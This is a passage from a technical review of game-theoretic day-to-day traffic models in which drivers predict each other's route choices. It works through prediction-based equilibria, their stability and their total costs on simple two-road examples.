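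The numbering also affects how we read the experimental evidence. Shen and colleagues justify stopping at 2 steps by citing experiments in which people average between 1 and 2, though they note that these were one-shot games with few players. A level 1 player in a one-shot game responds to a crowd that doesn't think, as a 0-step player does in repeated play, so an average of 1.5 in a one-shot game corresponds to only about half a step in repeated play. If the one-shot evidence carries over at all, it supports a population of mostly 0-step and 1-step players.

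Nax and Newton point out that the players need not be the same people in every round. Newcomers might use what the previous players did as a guide, some by responding to it and others by expecting their opponents to respond to it. A driver who has just moved to town can be a 1-step player on her first morning if she has seen yesterday's traffic report.

### Earlier models of prediction

This idea is older than cognitive hierarchy theory. Selten (1991), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games*, considered two large populations that play against each other repeatedly and see the strategies used in the previous period. In a preliminary version of the model, people adjust to the strategies they have seen. In the full version, they respond instead to a prediction of how the other population will adjust. They don't allow for the other population predicting too, so in today's terms they are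 all 1-step players.

Traffic researchers began to consider drivers' predictions after the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi collapsed in Minneapolis. In *Modeling the day-to-day traffic evolution process after an unexpected network disruption*, He and Liu (2012) studied how drivers changed their behaviour after the collapse. Most existing models assumed that drivers judge routes only by experience from previous days, but much of that experience was now out of date. Shen and colleagues highlight the study's finding that drivers avoided some of the normally shortest routes before they had any experience of the new traffic.

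He and Liu proposed a "prediction-correction" model, in which drivers form a picture of traffic on the changed network and gradually correct it as they travel. *Day-to-day traffic dynamics with strategic commuters* (Wu, Yin and Lynch, 2022) describes how drivers in the model combine each day's traffic with their previous prediction to form a new one, which they use to adjust the travel costs they expect. He and Liu fitted the model to traffic data from after the collapse and proved that, under mild assumptions, it leads to user equilibrium from any starting point.

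The bridge data are good evidence that drivers anticipate congestion, but they don't show how many layers of reasoning drivers used. Anyone can predict that traffic from a missing bridge will move to other routes. Shen and colleagues object that the model contains only one real act of prediction, which fades as experience accumulates. Drivers in the model don't predict each day how others will react to the previous day's traffic.

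Earlier models of day-to-day traffic had drivers compare the costs of routes and switch to gain the difference. *A marginal utility day-to-day traffic evolution model* (He and Peeta, 2016) adds a cost of switching, which comes from the driver's prediction of how others will respond to current traffic. A route with a low cost today is less attractive if the driver expects many others to move to it.

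Everyone in this model is a 1-step player who wrongly believes that everyone else is a 0-step player. On the unequal roads with the parameters above, such a population would expect 26.9% of traffic to take road 1, but 48.1% would take it. He and Peeta's model also runs in continuous time, and Shen and colleagues note that this makes it hard to fit to records of one trip a day. Their own framework uses discrete days and includes a mix of players who reason different numbers of steps, some of them more than one.

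### Thinking further without planning further

A 2-step player reasons through two layers of other people's thinking, but only about the next round. Wu and colleagues stress that commuters in the models of He and Liu and of He and Peeta do not optimise beyond the next day. Shen and colleagues' drivers don't either. A driver who expects road 1 to be slightly faster tomorrow may take it even if she will want to switch back the day after.

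Wu and colleagues instead model commuters who plan a whole sequence of days to keep their total cost low. Planning helps because switching routes has its own cost, which may outweigh a small saving that lasts one day. They look for an equilibrium in which everyone correctly predicts the traffic on every day of the plan, whereas k-step players look only one day ahead and are often wrong about one another. Wu and colleagues concede that human drivers may not be capable of such planning, and have in mind a future of automated vehicles and drivers with powerful navigation tools.

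Players can also have limited foresight without any mistaken layers of belief. Jehiel (1998), in *Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria*, describes two players who take turns to move and base each choice on a forecast of fixed length, as a chess player does when looking four moves ahead. This length is the number of future moves in the forecast, unlike k, which is the number of layers of reasoning about other people.

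A k-step player also does not choose a strategy for the repeated game as a whole. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the same two people play it many times, a player can follow a rule such as "cooperate until the other betrays me", which works because today's choice affects how the other will behave later. Nax and Newton mention work by Yuval Heller on players who know far in advance when such a series will end. When two such players meet, cooperation breaks down a considerable number of rounds before the end, so their foresight can hurt them. In Shen and colleagues' model, nobody rewards or punishes anyone. Players use yesterday's play only to predict today's, and one driver among thousands could not influence the rest anyway.

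### What players know about each other

The 2-step players have the same odd beliefs as in the one-shot theory. They know the exact ratio of 0-step to 1-step players, yet each is sure that nobody else is at step 2.

The ratio of 0-step to 1-step players that a 2-step player expects considerably affects his choice. After the even split on the unequal roads, he takes road 1 with probability 48.1% if he thinks all the others are 0-step players, and 28.4% if he thinks they are all 1-step players. If he thinks 80% are 0-step players and 20% are 1-step players, the probability is 43.9%.

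Shen and colleagues reply that no driver needs to know these numbers. They interpret q₀ and q₁ as a simplified measure of how strongly other drivers tend to predict, and suggest that the beliefs belong to a group of travellers rather than to each person in it. Individual drivers might have different rough impressions that average out to the right ratio. This is a reasonable reading of a model of aggregate traffic, but it doesn't explain why the average impression should be correct. An equally natural model would estimate q₀ separately, though this would add a parameter.

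Shen and colleagues also suggest that a player could be a large organisation that controls part of the traffic. A simple navigation app that reacts to current conditions would be at step 0, a service that predicts congestion and spreads out its users at step 1, and a traffic management centre that anticipates both at step 2. The Chinese service Gaode Maps reports that it balances traffic across routes, and users in online forums suspect that Waze does something similar, though Shen and colleagues admit that this evidence is not conclusive. An organisation with good data could plausibly know how many drivers use each kind of app, but it would have less reason to believe that no rival was as sophisticated as itself.

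Shen and colleagues adopt this assumption of overconfidence from Camerer and colleagues. It is easier to accept in a game played once, where players never find out that they were wrong, than in commuting, where they find out every day. In the worked example, the 1-step players expected 26.9% of traffic to be on road 1 and could see that evening that it was 37.5%. A sensible driver might conclude that other people were predicting too, but the model's 1-step players assume again the next morning that nobody else is.

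The evidence against her assumption can also disappear. If the population in the example plays a second round, the 1-step players expect 37.8% on road 1 and the actual share is 37.6%. Near the logit equilibrium, players make almost the same choice whether they respond to yesterday's traffic or to other people's responses, so a false belief about how others think produces a nearly correct forecast. But the model can settle at other fixed points, where the forecast is wrong by the same amount every day.

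## Equilibria when people move toward the cheapest option

A forecast that is wrong by the same amount every day can keep traffic away from user equilibrium permanently. This is clearest in the version of the model where people move towards roads with lower predicted cost, and more of them move when the difference is larger. People in this version make no random errors, so if traffic settles anywhere other than user equilibrium, their predictions are the cause.

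### The projection step

Transport researchers call the rule the network tatonnement process, from the French for groping one's way. It takes a group's current traffic on each road and subtracts γ times the road's predicted cost. The results no longer add up to the size of the group, so the rule adds the same amount to every road to restore the total. If that leaves a road with negative traffic, the rule sets it to zero and adjusts the other roads to keep the total correct. Mathematicians call this correction a projection because it finds the possible traffic pattern closest to the one the subtraction produced.

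Let yₖ be the list of k-step traffic on each road, measured as a share of all drivers. The update rule is

yₖ′ = αP[yₖ − γc(πₖ)] + (1 − α)yₖ

where c(πₖ) is the list of costs at the traffic that k-step players predict, and P is the projection. The predictions π₁ and π₂ come from the same rule, with γ̂ and α̂ in place of γ and α.

Suppose everyone is a 0-step player, traffic on the unequal roads is evenly split, and γ = 0.25. The costs are 2 and 1, so the subtraction leaves 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on road 1 and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on road 2. Adding 0.375 to each restores the total of 1, so the target is 37.5% on road 1 and 62.5% on road 2. With two roads there is a shortcut: the amount of traffic that leaves road 1 is

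(γ/2)(c₁ − c₂)

unless road 1 runs out of drivers first. After an even split, any γ above 1 would empty it.

The amount of traffic a group moves depends on the difference in predicted cost but not on the size of the group. If two groups predict the same costs, a group of 20% of drivers moves as much traffic as a group of 40%, so each driver in the smaller group is twice as likely to switch. This is an odd property for a model of individual drivers, but it simplifies the algebra.

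The projection also has a behavioural interpretation. The target is the traffic pattern that minimises

predicted total cost + (1/2γ) × (sum of squared changes in traffic).

The group wants cheap roads but is penalised for leaving its current ones, less so when γ is larger. In an earlier draft, Shen and colleagues note that game theorists call this rule the target projection dynamic. Tsakas and Voorneveld (2009) derive it in *The target projection dynamic* from short-sighted optimisation by players biased towards the status quo. These players do not predict anyone's reactions, and they come to rest only at Nash equilibria. When some players do predict reactions, other resting points become possible.

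### Mixed prediction-based equilibrium

Shen and colleagues call a fixed point of this rule a mixed prediction-based equilibrium. At such a point, each group uses only the roads it predicts will have the lowest cost. This resembles a Nash equilibrium, except that the groups rely on predicted costs, which may be wrong.

The actual sensitivity γ and the adjustment rate α do not appear in this condition. However small γ is, some of a group's traffic moves unless the group already uses only the roads it expects to be cheapest. The equilibria therefore depend on the cost functions, the step shares and the predicted parameters γ̂ and α̂, while γ and α affect how traffic moves between them.

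At least one equilibrium exists if the cost functions are continuous. The state of the model is a list showing how each group divides across the roads. The possible lists form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the update rule maps each list to a list in the same set. Small changes in traffic cause small changes in costs, predictions and targets, so the rule is continuous. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

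User equilibrium is always one of these fixed points. The 0-step players expect yesterday's costs, at which no road is cheaper than the ones in use, so they stay. The 1-step players predict this and expect the same traffic, so they stay too. The 2-step players correctly predict that neither group will move, so they also stay. This holds for any γ̂ because people who see no gain from switching don't switch, however sensitive others think they are.

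At user equilibrium, the groups can divide across the roads in many ways. On the unequal roads, 25% of all drivers must take road 1, but these could be 0-step players, 1-step players or a mixture. The other equilibria allow fewer ways to divide the groups.

Ma and He (2024), in *Multi-class within-day dynamic traffic equilibrium with strategic travel time information*, also model an equilibrium between two classes of travellers, but within a single day. One class receives current travel times, and the other receives forecasts that account for how the first class reacts to those times. Because the forecasts affect the traffic they predict, Ma and He also define their equilibrium as a fixed point.

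### A mistake that repeats every day

Suppose 60% of drivers on the unequal roads are 0-step players and 40% are 1-step players, with γ̂ = 0.75 and α̂ = 1. All the 0-step players take road 2, and all the 1-step players take road 1. Road 1 then costs 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, and road 2 costs 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

The 0-step players have no reason to move. The 1-step players could save 0.6 by changing roads, and they know yesterday's costs as well as anyone does. But they expect other drivers to respond to the same difference, so their forecast for road 1 is

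π₁ = 0.4 − (0.75/2) × 0.6 = 0.175.

If road 1 carried only 17.5% of the traffic, it would cost 1.35 and road 2 would cost 1.65. The 1-step players therefore stay on road 1, which again carries 40% of the traffic and costs 1.8. They make the same forecast the next morning.

The 1-step players on road 1, the costlier road, wrongly believe that everyone else is a 0-step player, so they expect more than half of the drivers there to leave overnight. But the 0-step players are already on road 2, and all the drivers on road 1 are 1-step players, each waiting for the others to leave.

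The 1-step players in this example need not overestimate how sensitive others are. The state is the same if γ is also 0.75, so that γ̂ is exactly right. Even with the correct sensitivity, people forecast wrongly when they apply it to drivers who do not behave as they assume.

If γ = 0.75, α = 1 and each group starts evenly divided between the roads, traffic reaches this state in two days. The day after the even split, all the 0-step players leave road 1, while enough 1-step players join it to bring its share of traffic to 38.75%. The following day, the remaining 1-step players join too, and the share reaches 40%. Traffic also returns to this state after a small disturbance. If 0-step players making up 5% of all traffic move to road 1, they all return to road 2 the next day, and the 1-step players stay where they are.

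With the same parameters, a different start can lead to user equilibrium. If half the 0-step players and none of the 1-step players begin on road 1, its share goes from 30% to 26.25%, then to 25.3%, and approaches 25%. So to predict where traffic will settle, we need to know how many drivers from each group are on each road, not just the total. No driver in the model knows this breakdown.

Adding people who think further ahead does not necessarily remove the mistaken state. Suppose the population is 40% 0-step, 40% 1-step and 20% 2-step players, and the 2-step players join the 0-step players on road 2. Road 1 still has 40% of the traffic. The 2-step players expect the 0-step players to leave road 1 and the 1-step players to move towards it, so they forecast that road 1 will have 31.25% of the traffic. This forecast is too low, but they correctly conclude that road 2 will be cheaper and stay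 there. In this state, the 1-step players do worse than both the 0-step and 2-step players.

Shen and colleagues suggest that a group could represent the users of a navigation service. In this example, a predictive service that directs 40% of all drivers onto road 1 would have to wrongly treat its own customers as drivers who are about to leave that road. This seems unlikely, since it assigned their routes. The mistake is more plausible among separate commuters who can see how many cars are on the road but not how the other drivers think.

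### When other equilibria appear

The 1-step players stay on the worse road only if they expect a large enough reaction to make it the better one. On the unequal roads, with α̂ = 1, they predict

π₁ = x − (γ̂/2)(4x − 1).

Subtracting the user equilibrium share of 1/4 from both sides gives

π₁ − 1/4 = (1 − 2γ̂)(x − 1/4).

If γ̂ is below 0.5, the forecast lies on the same side of 25% as the actual share, so the 1-step and 0-step players agree about which road is cheaper. At any fixed point other than user equilibrium, both groups would have to use only the cheaper road. But a road carrying all the traffic is the more expensive one, so user equilibrium is the only equilibrium.

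If γ̂ is above 0.5, the forecast crosses to the other side of 25%, so the groups prefer opposite roads and each can stay on the one it prefers. Keeping the forecast between 0 and 1 doesn't change which side of 25% it is on.

A mixed state also requires groups of the right size. With 1-step players on road 1 and 0-step players on road 2, road 1 is costlier only if 1-step players make up more than 25% of the population. If there are fewer, road 1 is cheaper and the 0-step players start to move there. The opposite arrangement, with 0-step players on road 1, requires 0-step players to make up less than 25%. So when γ̂ is above 0.5, there are no mixed states if the share of 1-step players is below 25%, one if it is between 25% and 75%, and two if it is above 75%.

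For any two roads with costs a₁x + b₁ and a₂(1 − x) + b₂, both in use at user equilibrium, the threshold is

γ̂ = 2/(a₁ + a₂).

The threshold is lower when costs rise more steeply with traffic, because the same imbalance then creates a larger cost difference and a larger predicted reaction. On the identical roads, where a₁ + a₂ = 8, the threshold is 0.25. If 1-step players expect others to adjust only part of the way, the product α̂γ̂ has to exceed the threshold instead, so believing that others have strong inertia makes the mistaken states less likely.

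### Each group leaves a road unused

In the example, each group uses only one of the two roads, and both roads carry traffic. More generally, Shen and colleagues prove that in populations of 0-step and 1-step players, each group leaves at least one route unused at any mixed prediction-based equilibrium other than user equilibrium. This holds even if all the routes would be in use at user equilibrium. With three or more routes, the groups may still share some of them.

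If 0-step players used every route and did not want to switch routes, all the routes would have the same actual cost, and traffic would be at user equilibrium.

If 1-step players used every route, all the routes would have the same cost at the traffic those players predict, so their forecast would be the user equilibrium. Shen and colleagues then argue that since actual traffic differs from that forecast, some 0-step players must be on a route that costs more than another, and they would move.

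This last step does not cover the case where all the 0-step players are already on the cheapest route. On the unequal roads, this happens at exactly γ̂ = 0.5, where the 1-step players predict 25% on road 1 whatever happened yesterday. Suppose 60% of drivers are 0-step players on road 2, 30% are 1-step players on road 1, and 10% are 1-step players on road 2. Road 1 costs 1.6 and road 2 costs 1.4, so the 0-step players stay. The 1-step players expect both roads to cost 1.5, so they stay too.

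On two roads with linear costs, this exception occurs only at one exact value of γ̂. With nonlinear costs, it can occur over a range of values, because the predicted reaction is no longer proportional to the imbalance. The result holds if we add the condition that the 1-step players' forecast is not itself a user equilibrium.

Shen and colleagues explain the unused routes by excessive anticipation. People avoid a route that looks cheap because they expect a crowd there, and they don't revise their next forecast when no crowd arrives. Shen and colleagues therefore expected the new equilibria to appear only when γ̂ was high enough, and checked this by simulation.

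The simulations use three parallel routes from a network that Wang, Guo and Huang studied experimentally in 2021. Half the travellers are 0-step players and half are 1-step players, with α = α̂ = 1. Each run begins with at least one route empty.

| Predicted sensitivity γ̂ | Where traffic settles |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | User equilibrium from every starting point |
| 1.3 | User equilibrium or another equilibrium, depending on the start |
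| 1.8 | As at 1.3, but more starting points lead to other equilibria |
| 2.5 | Other equilibria from every starting point |

These values cannot be compared directly with the threshold of 0.5 on the unequal roads, because γ̂ converts a cost difference into an amount of traffic and so depends on the units and the cost functions. The pattern is what we would expect from the two-road calculation, and Shen and colleagues report that it also held for many other parameter values. But the starting points are all at the edge of the possible range, so the proportion that leads to each equilibrium is not an estimate of how often real traffic would end up there.

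At γ̂ = 2.5, user equilibrium is still a fixed point, but none of the runs reaches it. A later section covers whether traffic returns to this equilibrium after a disturbance.

### A mistaken equilibrium can cost less in total

The mixed state on the unequal roads is unfair to the 1-step players, but it is slightly better for drivers as a whole. Since total demand is 1, the total cost is also the average cost per driver:

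0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.44.

At user equilibrium it is 1.5. This is possible because user equilibrium doesn't minimise total cost. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) repeats the standard point that total travel time is higher at user equilibrium than at the social optimum, the traffic pattern that minimises it.

User equilibrium doesn't minimize total travel time because drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. At user equilibrium on the unequal roads, an extra driver on road 2 slows down three quarters of the traffic, while an extra driver on road 1 slows down only a quarter. Moving some drivers from road 2 to road 1 would reduce the total, even though those drivers would be worse off. The total is lowest, at 1.4375, when 37.5% of drivers take road 1. Because of the 1-step players' mistake, 40% of drivers take road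 1, which is very close to that share.

The benefit depends on how many people make the mistake. If 60% of drivers are 1-step players and 40% are 0-step players, road 1 costs 2.2 and road 2 costs 0.8. The average cost is then 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.64, which is higher than at user equilibrium.

| State on the unequal roads | Share on road 1 | Cost of road 1 | Cost of road 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
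| User equilibrium | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lowest total cost | 37.5% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.4375 |
| Mixed state, p₀ = 0.6 | 40% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Mixed state, p₀ = 0.4 | 60% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.64 |

To find the general condition, let T(x) be the total cost when a share x takes road 1, and let x\* be the user equilibrium share. For two roads with straight-line costs,

T(x) − T(x\*) = (a₁ + a₂)(x − x\*)(x − a₂/(a₁ + a₂))

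with

x\* = (a₂ + b₂ − b₁)/(a₁ + a₂).

The difference is negative only when x lies between x\* and a₂/(a₁ + a₂). When x equals a₂/(a₁ + a₂), the two roads have equal congestion costs and differ only in their fixed costs, b₁ and b₂. On the unequal roads, this range is 25% to 50%, which includes 40% but not 60%.

In a mixed state, x is the share of whichever group uses road 1, so there are two ways to do better than user equilibrium:

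- The 1-step players use road 1, b₁ is greater than b₂, and p₁ lies between x\* and a₂/(a₁ + a₂).
- The 0-step players use road 1, b₁ is less than b₂, and p₀ lies between a₂/(a₁ + a₂) and x\*.

In the condition for 0-step players on road 1, the main text of Shen and colleagues has a₁ instead of a₂ in the formula for x\*. The derivation in their appendix correctly uses a₂. The error makes no difference if congestion raises the cost of both roads at the same rate.

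In both cases, the 1-step players have to be on the road with the higher fixed cost. Selfish drivers underuse that road, and more of them stay on it because of the mistaken forecast. If the fixed costs are equal, as on the identical roads, selfish drivers don't underuse either road, and every mixed state has a higher cost than user equilibrium.

No player in the model aims to lower the total cost, although Shen and colleagues compare the favourable cases to traffic organised for the common good. Whether the total falls depends on the share of 1-step players. When it does, only the 0-step players gain. In the example, their cost falls from 1.5 to 1.2, while that of the 1-step players rises to 1.8. The 1-step players therefore have a good reason to change how they predict, but their method is fixed in the model.

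## Equilibria when choice is noisy

In the mistaken states of the previous section, each group was entirely on one road, because all its members chose the road they expected to be better. With logit responses, some drivers in every group take the road they expect to be worse, so each group uses both roads. Wrong forecasts can still move the equilibrium or create additional equilibria.

### The fixed-point equations

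Shen and colleagues call a fixed point of the logit version a mixed prediction-based stochastic equilibrium. At such a point, each group's share on road 1 already equals its target:

z₀ = R(x, θ)

z₁ = R(π₁, θ)

z₂ = R(π₂, θ)

where x = p₀z₀ + p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ is the total share, R is the logit response, and π₁ and π₂ are the forecasts from the update rule, calculated at x.

As in the cost-seeking version, the adjustment rate α doesn't appear in the equilibrium condition. Unlike γ, the actual sensitivity θ does appear, because even when traffic is the same every day, it determines how many drivers take the worse road by mistake.

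Shen and colleagues write the general form of this condition with predicted traffic in the exponent of the logit formula, but it should be predicted cost, as in their update rule.

With two roads, an equilibrium always exists. Every quantity above depends only on x, so the equations reduce to x = F(x). The logit formula never gives a road all the traffic or none of it, so F(0) is above 0 and F(1) is below 1. The curve of F starts above the 45-degree line and ends below it, and it has no jumps, so it must cross the line somewhere. For larger networks, Shen and colleagues rely on continuity, as they did for the cost-seeking version. Neither argument limits the number of equilibria.

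### When the logit equilibrium is a fixed point

Suppose that higher-step players judge other people's sensitivity correctly, so θ̂ = θ. Let x\* be a logit equilibrium, which means that x\* = R(x\*, θ), and suppose that a share x\* of every group is on road 1. The 0-step players expect x\* again. The forecast of the 1-step players is

π₁ = α̂R(x\*, θ) + (1 − α̂)x\* = α̂x\* + (1 − α̂)x\* = x\*.

The 2-step players therefore expect both lower groups to choose x\*, so their forecast is also x\*. Every group's target is R(x\*, θ) = x\*, so no group changes its split. The logit equilibrium is a fixed point for any step shares and any α̂.

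The proof fails when θ̂ differs from θ, because R(x\*, θ̂) is then usually not x\*. On the unequal roads with θ = 1, the logit equilibrium has 37.6% of drivers on road 1, which costs about 0.5 more than road 2. A 1-step player with θ̂ = 3 overestimates how sensitive other drivers are to this difference, and so expects only 18.0% of traffic on road 1. At that share road 1 would cost less than road 2, so 56.9% of the 1-step players take it, and the logit equilibrium no longer holds.

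In the cost-seeking version, misjudging others' sensitivity to cost did no harm at user equilibrium, where the roads in use cost the same. At a logit equilibrium, a cost difference usually persists, and the forecast depends on how players expect others to react to it. The exception is a logit equilibrium with equal costs, such as the even split on the identical roads, which is a fixed point whatever θ̂ is.

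Shen and colleagues also state that the converse is false, because some fixed points are not logit equilibria even when θ̂ = θ. They say an example is easy to construct but omit it to save space. In an earlier draft, they report that simulations of the logit version had several equilibria, as in the cost-seeking version, but they don't show those simulations either.

The following examples are new calculations for the two pairs of roads, not results from their paper. The populations consist of 0-step and 1-step players unless stated otherwise.

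### Misjudged sensitivity moves the equilibrium

Take the unequal roads with θ = 1, equal numbers of 0-step and 1-step players, and α = α̂ = 1. The equilibrium share on road 1 solves

x = ½R(x, 1) + ½R(R(x, θ̂), 1).

The first term comes from the 0-step players and the second from the 1-step players. Each value of θ̂ in the table has exactly one solution, which we can find by trial and error.

| Predicted sensitivity θ̂ | 1-step forecast for road 1 | 0-step players on road 1 | 1-step players on road 1 | All drivers on road 1 | Average cost |
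|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41.1% | 26.9% | 34.0% | 1.442 |
| 1 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 1.438 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 28.3% | 68.3% | 48.3% | 1.484 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50% | 1.5 |

Noise alone raises road 1's share from 25% at user equilibrium to 37.6%. Wrong beliefs about other people's sensitivity move the share above or below that level.

The share rises with θ̂ because road 1 is the slower road at all of these equilibria. The more sensitive 1-step players think others are, the emptier they expect road 1 to be, and the more of them take it. The 0-step players partly offset this by moving to road 2 as road 1 gets more crowded.

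When θ̂ = 0, the 1-step players believe that everyone else chooses at random, as a level 1 player does in a one-shot game. This belief is wrong, but it helps them. They expect road 1 to cost 1 more than road 2, when it actually costs only 0.36 more, so fewer of them choose it by mistake. Their average cost is 1.42, compared with 1.47 for the 0-step players, who know exactly what the roads will cost. At θ̂ = 3, the 1-step players expect road 1 to be cheaper, and they do much worse, with an average cost of 1.67 compared with 1.30 for the 0-step players.

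No value of θ̂ brings the share of drivers on road 1 down to 25%. At that share, the two roads would be equally good, so half the 0-step players would choose road 1. Since 0-step players are half the population, those on road 1 would already make up 25% of all drivers. Some 1-step players would also choose road 1, so the total would exceed 25%.

The equilibrium shifts less when 1-step players predict inertia. If θ̂ = 3 and they expect others to adjust only halfway (α̂ = 0.5), the equilibrium share is 41.2% instead of 48.3%. The actual adjustment rate does not affect this result.

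As the previous section showed, any share between 25% and 50% on road 1 gives a lower average cost than the 1.5 of user equilibrium. The correct prediction at θ̂ = 1 gives an average cost very close to the lowest possible, but this is a coincidence of the numbers used here.

### One equilibrium becomes three

The second effect can occur even when players judge sensitivity correctly. On the identical roads with θ = θ̂ = 1 and α = α̂ = 1, the even split is the logit equilibrium, so by the proof above it is also a fixed point of the prediction model. Whether traffic stays near it depends on the share of 0-step players.

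It helps to measure the imbalance between the roads instead of the share on one of them. Let u = 2x − 1, which is 0 at an even split, 1 when everyone is on road 1 and −1 when everyone is on road 2. The cost difference is then

4x − 4(1 − x) = 4u

so a share 1/(1 + exp(4u)) of the 0-step players takes road 1. In terms of imbalance, this is

2/(1 + exp(4u)) − 1 = −tanh(2u)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The minus sign means that the 0-step players lean towards whichever road was less crowded yesterday.

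The 1-step players expect everyone to do this, so they respond to an imbalance of −tanh(2u) instead of u. Putting it into the same formula gives

−tanh(2 × (−tanh(2u))) = tanh(2 tanh(2u)).

The two minus signs cancel, so the 1-step players lean towards yesterday's more crowded road. With both groups together, the next day's imbalance is

u′ = −p₀ tanh(2u) + p₁ tanh(2 tanh(2u)).

Close to zero, tanh(v) is nearly equal to v, so the first term is about −2p₀u and the second about 4p₁u. Since p₁ = 1 − p₀, the slope at the even split is

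4p₁ − 2p₀ = 4 − 6p₀.

Suppose that 51% of drivers took road 1 yesterday. About 48% of the 0-step players take it today, overshooting an even split by twice the original imbalance. The 1-step players expect that 48% and see room on road 1, so 54% of them take it. The total share of drivers on road 1 depends on how many are in each group.

| Share of 0-step players | Slope at the even split | Road 1's share the day after 51% | Where traffic ends up |
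|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2 | 48.0% | Alternates between 97.9% and 2.1% |
| 70% | −0.2 | 49.8% | 50% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 51.6% | 62.6%, or 37.4% if road 2 starts ahead |

### Why the share of 0-step players matters

If everyone is a 0-step player, nobody allows for the overshoot, and traffic swings from one road to the other, as in the first section. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-road model that includes this case. When drivers respond only to the last round's costs, traffic converges to the equilibrium from any start if sensitivity is below a threshold, but almost every start leads to a two-round cycle if sensitivity is above it. On the identical roads, θ = 1 is twice the threshold. That sensitivity is plausible, since Bielawski and colleagues note that experiments often suggest high values, though the number depends on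 the units used for cost.

With 70% 0-step players, the two groups almost cancel each other out. The 0-step players leave the crowded road, and enough 1-step players go there to replace them, even though every 1-step player is wrong about the population. The split therefore settles quickly, even from a very uneven start. If 90% of players start on road 1, its share is 32.0%, 58.9%, 46.9% and 50.7% on the next four days.

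With 40% 0-step players, the 1-step players more than replace those who leave. A road that starts slightly ahead therefore gains more traffic each day. From 51%, its share rises to 51.6%, then 52.5%, and reaches 62.4% on the eighth day. The growth stops near 62.6% because choice is noisy and the 0-step players increasingly avoid the crowded road. By then 26.7% of the 0-step players and 86.6% of the 1-step players are on road 1, which adds up to

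0.4 × 26.7% + 0.6 × 86.6% = 62.6%.

The cost is now 2.51 on road 1 and 1.49 on road 2. The 1-step players expect 26.7% of traffic on road 1, which would make the costs 1.07 and 2.93. Their forecast is wrong for the whole population because it correctly predicts only the 0-step players, and 60% of drivers are 1-step players. This is the same mistake as in the previous section, except that noise now keeps some of each group on both roads.

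There are now three equilibria: 50%, 62.6% and 37.4%. The even split is still a fixed point, but traffic moves away from it after any disturbance. The other two are fixed points but not logit equilibria, even though θ̂ = θ, a case Shen and colleagues left out. Their average cost is 2.13, compared with 2 at the even split, and it is higher for 1-step players (2.37) than for 0-step players (1.76).

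Extra equilibria are unusual in a game of this kind. Each road's cost depends only on its own traffic and rises with it, so drivers who don't predict have a single logit equilibrium. *On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) proves that continuous logit adjustment leads to one equilibrium from any start in a class of games that includes such roads. It links new equilibria to games with several strict Nash equilibria, in which anyone who switched alone would lose. The identical roads have only one user equilibrium, and all drivers have the same costs, so the extra equilibria come from prediction alone.

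### The two limits of the stable range

The even split is stable when the slope 4 − 6p₀ is between −1 and 1, so p₀ must be between 1/2 and 5/6. Below 1/2, there are too many 1-step players and traffic piles up on one road. Above 5/6, there are too few to stop the daily overshoot.

As p₀ falls below 1/2, the two new equilibria separate gradually from the even split. The busier road carries about 54% of traffic at p₀ = 0.49, 58% at 0.45, 63% at 0.4 and 79% at 0.2. If everyone is a 1-step player, that road carries 97.9%.

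That last figure is also one of the two states that a population of 0-step players alternates between, because 1-step players choose today what 0-step players would choose tomorrow. The 0-step players return to the same state every second day, so 1-step players who start in that state stay in it. Almost all of them keep taking the same road, and each morning they expect it to be nearly empty.

At the other limit, the change is sudden. As soon as p₀ passes 5/6, any small disturbance grows into a swing between about 72% and 28%. A large enough disturbance can also cause the swing when p₀ is slightly below 5/6. At p₀ = 0.83, traffic that starts at 52% returns to an even split, but traffic that starts at 60% ends up alternating between 71% and 29%.

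In the model of Bielawski and colleagues, if traffic returns to an equilibrium after small disturbances, it also reaches that equilibrium from any other starting point. The example at p₀ = 0.83 shows that this can fail once some drivers predict the others. Checking how traffic responds to small disturbances is then not enough to predict what happens after a large one, such as a road closure.

### Sensitivity and 2-step players

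The point at which extra equilibria appear depends on θ̂ as well as the step shares. On the identical roads with θ = 1, the slope at the even split is 4θ̂p₁ − 2p₀. It exceeds 1, and the two uneven equilibria appear, when

p₁ > 3/(4θ̂ + 2).

For equilibria other than the even split to exist at θ̂ = 1, more than half the population must be 1-step players. At θ̂ = 3, the threshold is only about 21%, because each 1-step player expects more people to leave the crowded road and reacts to that. At θ̂ = 0.5 it is 75%, and at θ̂ = 0.25 or less, the even split is the only equilibrium even if everyone is a 1-step player.

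The unequal roads can also have several equilibria. When θ = θ̂ = 1, there is only one for any mix of 0-step and 1-step players, because drivers react too weakly to produce more. If θ̂ rises to 3 and everyone is a 1-step player, there are three equilibria, with 7.0%, 23.5% and 72.9% of traffic on road 1, and the middle one is unstable. None of them matches the logit equilibrium of 37.6%, so misjudging sensitivity here changes both the number of equilibria and where they are.

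Drivers who think one step further can remove the extra equilibria. Return to the identical roads with θ = θ̂ = 1, and suppose that 2-step players replace a fifth of the population that settled at 62.6%. The population is then 32% 0-step, 48% 1-step and 20% 2-step players. The 2-step players know that there are two 0-step players for every three 1-step players, so after a day at 62.6% they forecast

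0.4 × 26.7% + 0.6 × 86.6% = 62.6%.

The 2-step players conclude that road 1 will be crowded, and only 26.7% of them take it. Road 1's share falls to 55.4% the next day and then returns to 50%, which is now the only equilibrium. In the cost-seeking example of the previous section, the same proportion of 2-step players made no difference, because the 1-step players stayed on road 1 whatever the 2-step players did. With logit responses, the 1-step players react to the size of the imbalance, so when the 2-step players reduce it, fewer 1-step players choose the crowded road.

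### The same pattern without prediction

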